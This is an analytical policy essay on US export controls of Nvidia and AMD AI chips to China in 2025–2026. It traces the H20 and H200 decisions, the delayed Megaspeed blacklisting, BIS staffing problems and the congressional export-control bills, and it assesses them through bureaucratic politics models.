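Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to stay below the 2023 limits. On April 9, 2025, the government told the company that it needed a license to sell the chip there. NVIDIA (2025) disclosed in a filing that the government's stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On April 14, the government said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that it also applied to AMD's MI308. In its results for the quarter, NVIDIA (2025)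 put the resulting charge at $4.5 billion and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s.

It is not clear who persuaded the administration to impose the restriction, but its reversal is better documented. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, appealed directly to Trump, and in July the company announced that the government had promised it licenses. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. Trump described the H20 as "obsolete", which two analysts told The Wire China sounded like Nvidia's private talking points. Lutnick gave a different reason on CNBC, saying that the sales were part of a trade deal in which China would supply rare earth magnets. By late August the administration had not written the 15 percent arrangement into any regulation, and Nvidia's finance chief said some licenses might allow shipments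 without the payment.

Huang also wanted to sell a reduced version of a chip from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation. Trump said in August that he might allow one with 30 to 50 percent less performance. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, pointed out that Nvidia's B300 would outperform the H100 even at half its performance. Saif Khan, who had helped design the Biden controls, said that unlimited sales of such chips would effectively cancel the policy, because Chinese companies could buy more of them.

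Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in South Korea on October 30. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick opposed the sale beforehand, and that Rubio and others warned Trump it would threaten national security. Trump did not offer Xi the chip.

None of the three took the position his office would suggest. State would be expected to want room for diplomacy, a trade negotiator to want something to offer in negotiations, and Commerce to favor the sale. Rubio had criticized China for years in the Senate, so his view fits what Allison called "baggage". The agreement among the three also looks more like persuasion, as Bendor and Hammond used the term, than an exchange of concessions.

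On December 8, 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200, but not its Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the sales. Huang had met Trump the week before. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more memory, so its performance score under the export rules is also about 15,830, more than three times the 2023 limit. Sacks and others in the administration argued that selling good American chips in China would take customers from Huawei and weaken its incentive to catch up. Critics answered that computing power was what China lacked most. Liza Tobin, a former NSC official, had already said that selling the weaker H20 gave China a "bridge" until it could make its own chips.

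BIS carried out the decision with a rule released on January 13, 2026. The agency would now judge license applications case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 and had memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters had to certify that American customers would not face shortages and have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. For each product, the total processing power they shipped to China could not exceed half of what they sold in the United States. The next day, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on such chips. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan enter the United States for testing, and the government can collect its share when they arrive.

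The H200 falls between the H20 and Blackwell in performance, so the outcome resembles a compromise, but it may not have come from bargaining among officials. Trump had heard from Huang on one side and most of his senior advisers on the other, and he could have chosen the middle option himself.

### How much influence did Nvidia have?

The best support for the claim that Huang persuaded Trump directly is the timing. Policy moved toward Nvidia's interests after their contacts in the summer and again in December. Under Biden, when the company had to work through officials, its lobbying had mostly failed. Several people told The Wire China that in private meetings Nvidia's representatives had dismissed their opponents as dumb or uninformed.

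Access did not always get Nvidia what it wanted. The company lost over the H20 in April and over Blackwell in October. It lost again in November 2026, when BIS restricted chips for overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies. Trump's regard for Huang evidently did not stop that rule. Combs (2026) reports in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* that Huang resigned that month and that Trump said bringing him back "isn't a bad idea".

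There is less reason to think that Nvidia worked through sympathetic agencies. Its clearest ally was Sacks, a White House adviser who did not run a department and had his own reasons for opposing Biden's rules. Commerce gave Nvidia what it wanted on the Diffusion Rule in 2025, but then drafted a strict replacement, and its secretary reportedly opposed the Blackwell sale.

Trump may also have wanted the sales for trade reasons, regardless of what Nvidia told him. Axios described him as seeing chip exports as a bargaining tool, and the administration used export controls unrelated to Nvidia in the same way. In May 2025 it restricted chip-design software in retaliation for China's limits on rare earths, then lifted the restriction in July after Beijing agreed to resume some sales. That autumn Kessler, the head of BIS, extended restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, an idea Estevez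 had rejected. Transport Topics reported that China responded within days with new limits on rare earth magnets, and the administration suspended the subsidiary rule as part of the truce between Trump and Xi.

Trade negotiations with China explain the H20 reversal well but are a weaker explanation for the H200 approval, because Trump allowed those sales more than five weeks after the truce and named no Chinese concession in return. Huang's lobbying, Sacks's argument about Huawei and the prospect of revenue are more likely causes of the H200 approval, though the evidence does not show how much each mattered.

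There is less evidence of a steady national strategy. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new controls on chipmaking components and did not propose removing existing ones. Dean Ball, one of its main writers, told The Wire China after leaving government that the military rationale for chip controls was "a nice lie" and that the real aim was economic competition. Disagreement among senior officials about the purpose of the controls would help explain why the policy kept changing.

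### Bargaining with a smaller NSC staff

In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, the NSC's senior director for technology, after meeting the far-right activist Laura Loomer. The administration later closed Feith's directorate and replaced it with a team working on supply chains. In July State closed its office for emerging technology. A former State official said a few people now made AI policy, chiefly Lutnick and Sacks. Even BIS was sometimes left out. Three people said Kessler had limited access to Lutnick, and BIS staff had no part in drafting the controls on chip-design software.

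These changes removed much of the formal process that Allison's model depends on. Without NSC staff to carry disputes to the president, officials with strong objections have to reach Trump in person, as do chief executives. Krasner had called access to the president the most important channel, and it mattered more once the others had weakened.

Senior officials' opposition to the Blackwell sale shows that internal argument continued. Rubio had a second reason to take part because he was also acting as national security adviser. The opponents won that argument but gained no lasting control over the policy, and six weeks later Trump approved sales of the H200.

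The bureaucratic politics model fits the failed replacement rule better than it fits the Nvidia decisions. Kohl found that bureaucratic politics flourished where presidents paid little attention, and Trump seems to have been much less involved in the draft rule than in Huang's requests. Commerce produced six versions of the draft and sent it out of the department before the White House objected. A stronger NSC staff would probably have found the disagreement earlier.

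The November 2026 rule complicates the account of decline. It requires a license for chips going to any data center that will provide Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s. It also adds license requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, restoring some of the Diffusion Rule's protection against diversion. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the NSC.

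Agencies rarely credit their own regulations to someone else, and Commerce may have wanted to distance itself from an unpopular measure. If the statement is accurate, the NSC could still direct a major rule, and BIS had given up the drafting role that was its main source of power. Treasury's part is just as surprising, because a department expected to prefer calm relations with Beijing helped write the tightest new restriction of Trump's second term on China's access to computing power.

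## The Megaspeed listing and the export-control bills in Congress

Before the Treasury Department helped write the November 2026 rule, it disagreed with Commerce for months over whether to add Megaspeed to the Entity List. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing capacity for training AI models, had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and officials suspected it of helping Chinese customers evade the controls. Treasury wanted the company listed, but Commerce did not add it until November 23, 2026, although President Trump had reportedly approved action three times. This is the most promising case for Allison's model because one department seems to have delayed a step that the president and several other departments supported.

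### From the investigation to the listing

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list. That month, Commerce agents and Singaporean law enforcement inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, who left in August. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors do not appear to have charged it. An Entity List entry goes further than Nvidia's refusal to sell because it binds every seller of goods covered by US export rules.

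Most of what is known about the internal dispute comes from *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), an Axios report based on six unnamed people who had heard the discussions or been briefed on them. They said Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on November 5, 2026. In May, he and other officials also received a highly classified memo about the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, whom US intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and others later pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to act, but one source said "they were refusing".

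On November 5 Lutnick met Bessent, Hegseth, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Marco Rubio in the White House Situation Room. By Caputo and Curi's account, Bessent asked why Commerce was resisting, and the others sided with him. Lutnick appeared to agree, then muttered that he needed to check with the president. Someone suggested checking that day, so the group went to the Oval Office, where Trump telephoned Elon Musk. Musk backed the controls, while Lutnick warned that they would start a trade war with China. Trump told them to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to develop options and come back, and the others told him to carry out the decision. He had not done so when the story appeared six days later.

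A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and would not immediately comment on the other allegations. The sources seem to have been mostly Lutnick's opponents, so the unflattering details deserve some caution.

Bessent confirmed the basic disagreement in a CNBC interview on November 13. He said Treasury, Defense, State and the trade representative had favored listing Megaspeed "for months", but that "Commerce has the pen". He would not discuss the Situation Room meeting (Rogelberg 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). An on-record statement from a cabinet member is better evidence than the anonymous accounts, though Bessent was a party to the dispute and had an interest in blaming Commerce.

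BIS listed Megaspeed ten days later, with six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. One reportedly belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba, which said the firm had never diverted restricted chips. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. Faisal (2026) noted in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* that these were the first additions to the Entity List since October 2025.

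### Approved but unpublished

The committee that votes on listings kept working during that gap. In June 2026, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported that the committee had approved more than 100 companies for listing the year before, but that Commerce had not published their names. The companies included the AI developer DeepSeek and CXMT, China's top maker of memory chips. One source said that at least 75 of the approved Chinese firms worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Philip Luck of CSIS told Reuters that the list had not gone so long without an addition in more than a decade.

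An approved listing does not bind exporters until BIS publishes it, and BIS has no deadline for doing so. The appeal procedure is little help because it is meant for departments that lose a vote, and the departments complaining here won theirs. They can only take the complaint to the White House, as Bessent and his allies did. American suppliers can therefore keep selling to a company for a year after a majority votes to restrict it. The unpublished listings show why Allison cared which office carries out a decision.

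Several people told Reuters that Kessler had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly explain the gap in listings, but said it used many tools, including the Entity List, "on a daily basis".

BIS attributed the Megaspeed listing to the committee, which can add a name only by vote, so the committee did vote on it, but BIS did not say when. Bessent said only that departments were "in favor", which could describe a vote or just an opinion.

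If the vote came well before November, Commerce delayed acting on a formal decision, as it apparently did with the other companies. If the vote came only in November, the other departments had not used their power as members to propose a listing. Commerce, as chair, might have failed to circulate a proposal, but nobody has reported that it did.

They may also have lacked the votes. The trade representative has no seat on the committee, and Bessent did not mention Energy, which has one. Treasury joins only "where appropriate". If it took part, Treasury, State and Defense had three of the five votes. Without it, State and Defense had two of four, and Energy's position would have decided the matter.

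### Who took which side

Hegseth supported the listing, as one would expect from the Defense Department. Bessent pushed hardest for it, even though the Treasury is supposed to want calm relations with Beijing and Lutnick thought the listing would start a trade war. Greer also supported it, although he negotiates trade agreements and had his own reasons to protect the truce with China.

Rubio was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. A secretary of state might have wanted to protect relations with Singapore and Beijing, while a national security adviser would normally put security first. Rubio favored restriction, which fit his long-standing views on China, so his choice is weak evidence of how much an official's position depends on his office.

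Lutnick's resistance fits Commerce's expected interest in protecting sales. But a year earlier, *The Wall Street Journal* had named him among the officials who opposed selling Blackwell chips to China, and in early 2026 his department drafted licensing rules that the White House found too strict. He seems to have been more protective of business already under way. Officials wanted Oracle to cancel a $7 billion deal to lease chips to the Chinese company Tencent. Kessler told them that Lutnick objected because canceling the deal would stop the shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips, according to a *New York Times* report that Rogelberg cites.

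These positions can be reconciled, since refusing to sell a new product causes less trouble than canceling a deal or blacklisting a company. But while Commerce's interests may explain Lutnick's views in both years, they do so only after the fact.

Kessler championed the subsidiary rule in the autumn of 2025, and China retaliated against it. If the accounts of his later caution are right, he changed course while in the same job, either because he had learned from the retaliation or because he had received instructions.

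### Trump's part in the delay

If Trump gave a firm order in May and Commerce ignored it until November, the case resembles the Navy's slowness to move the Cuban blockade and is strong evidence of agency power. But one official told Caputo and Curi that Lutnick had previously met privately with Trump to change his mind. If Trump wavered after such meetings, Lutnick's influence came from his access to the president, which supports Krasner's view.

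Trump had reason to waver because either side could easily upset his truce with Xi Jinping. As part of the truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had suspended the subsidiary rule until November 9, 2026, four days after the Oval Office meeting. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters in June that the lack of listings showed trade policy "overshadowing" a national security tool. On that view, Kessler and Lutnick were following the president's priorities even when they frustrated his specific decisions.

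Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump had made it "very clear" that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100, according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026). But Bessent's account didn't match the president's policy, because Trump had publicly approved sales of the H200, the H100's successor.

Control over publication was valuable to Lutnick because Trump did not follow up. As long as BIS published nothing, Lutnick got his way, and his opponents had to win the argument again each time. This agency power depended on Trump's tolerance, since he could have dismissed Lutnick at any time in those six months. Rogelberg cites a Reuters report that senior White House officials were considering Lutnick's removal in November, but he was still in office in early December.

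The approvals in May and August led to no listing, but the November approval led to one within 18 days. Trump had made the last decision in front of all the main opponents of delay, which would have made it harder to reopen in private. The scandal over Jensen Huang also broke in the press within days, and he left Nvidia and had returned to lead it by the time of the listing. The departments had already supported restriction for months, but the scandal made further delay dangerous for Lutnick, who now faced public demands from senators to explain himself. The effect on other companies was small, and neither DeepSeek nor CXMT appeared in the November listing.

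### Staff shortages and slow licenses

A staff shortage may have caused some of the delay at BIS. Transport Topics reported that the bureau had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19 percent of its staff. Those who left included the director responsible for semiconductor licensing and, according to some people, at least 15 licensing officers. The number of licenses BIS processed fell by about 25 percent in 2025. In the first half of that year, chip companies waited an average of 76 days for licenses to sell to allies such as Canada and Japan, about twice the average processing time in fiscal 2023.

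A person familiar with the bureau's operations attributed the fall in licenses partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent drop in applications. Together, these could account for nearly all of the fall. If applications fell to 85 percent of their earlier level and BIS processed nothing during the shutdown, it would have handled 0.85 × (322 ÷ 365), or about 75 percent, of the previous year's number. This estimate may count some of the decline twice, because companies probably filed fewer applications while the government was closed. The shutdown also began in October, so it cannot explain the long waits earlier in the year. An instruction to suspend license processing soon after the administration took office explains those waits better. One person said the pause lasted for months.

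Kessler's methods may have slowed the work further. Several people told Transport Topics that he insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every license. BIS handles more than a hundred a day, and his predecessors rarely weighed in on individual applications. The regulations give the under secretary a defined role only in appeals. The same people said Lutnick often demanded the final word as well.

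The person familiar with the bureau called the account of Lutnick's involvement false and denied that closer supervision had caused a backlog. White House spokesman Kush Desai defended a "nimble and hands-on approach" and said the government would no longer "rubberstamp" decisions affecting national security.

Bendor and Hammond's criticism that Allison's second and third models overlap applies well here. Sending every license through one official is a routine that slows the whole bureau, but Kessler chose it, and it gives him power over each applicant. When companies complained about delays, he reportedly told them to call him to get a license approved.

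The organizational process model explains slow licenses better than it explains the Megaspeed case. A listing requires only a short amendment. BIS completed one within 18 days of the Oval Office meeting, and in the same month it issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which amended ten parts of the export regulations. A lack of staff cannot explain why BIS published no additions for a year after its committee had approved more than 100.

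### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress were unhappy with BIS before the scandal. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls, told Transport Topics that the bureau's leaders had a "baseless distrust" of career staff. But Congress had failed once before to limit chip sales by law. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to add the GAIN AI Act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the bill. BIS adopted a milder version of the idea in January 2026, when it required H200 exporters to certify that American customers would not face shortages.

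Banks tried again in July 2026 and got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the next NDAA (WBIW, 2026, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*). Two related bills went in as well. Beijing objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the measures (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*).

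The table follows the account in Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, of what the bills would do.

| Bill | Main provisions | Whose discretion it would limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | The president's and Commerce's, over which chips to sell |
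| Chip Security Act | Makes Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Commerce's, over whether to require tracking |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment; gives partner governments 150 days to align their controls | The president's and the departments', over the pace of talks with allies |

The 18-month ban would be the greatest change. Trump considered allowing a weakened Blackwell chip in 2025, and under the ban he could not approve a chip of that class even if Huang persuaded him to. The 30-day window is a weaker check. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has generally had to pass a measure that the president can veto in order to block an executive action. The window would still give opponents of a sale notice and time to object.

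The AI OVERWATCH Act would also cover Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers, which BIS restricted by rule in November. A later administration could withdraw that rule on its own but would need Congress to repeal a law. The Chip Security Act would take a choice away from Commerce but give it more work and a larger enforcement role. As Faisal describes them, none of the bills would set a deadline for publishing Entity List decisions, so BIS could still leave approved listings unpublished.

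On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three bills to the NDAA. House and Senate leaders had already accepted them, and his was the last approval needed. The House had passed an earlier version of the defense bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In early December the final version still had to pass both chambers.

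### Did Congress force the listing?

The argument that Congress forced Commerce to act rests mainly on timing. By mid-November senators of both parties were demanding that Lutnick explain himself, and he had agreed to testify before the Banking Committee. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said Lutnick owed an answer "in front of God and country", and the Megaspeed listing followed within days.

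But congressional pressure does not explain why the other departments wanted the listing, which they had sought for months. Trump's first reported approval also came before the export-control bills entered the NDAA, and when Banks succeeded in July, BIS did not respond with new listings. Congressional pressure is a plausible explanation for when Commerce gave way, but Trump's order, the press coverage and the threat to Lutnick's job all came in the same few weeks.

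Bendor and Hammond saw allies in Congress as a source of leverage over presidents. Bessent's interview shows that such allies can also help one department against another. Whether or not he intended it, he gave senators a specific accusation to put to Lutnick.

The hearings also produced evidence of Nvidia's influence over Commerce. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified to having direct access to shape export rules before Commerce issued them. According to Kim, Teter had also shared drafts with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. Agencies often consult industry, but sharing drafts with companies in the country the rules target would be much more serious. The testimony was about how rules are written, and there is no comparable evidence that Nvidia tried to keep Megaspeed off the Entity List.

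Lutnick's hearing was moved from December 10 to December 17. According to *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026), the committee authorized Scott to subpoena him if he failed to appear, and nobody audibly objected. Senators could ask him when the End-User Review Committee voted on Megaspeed and whether Trump ever told him to wait.
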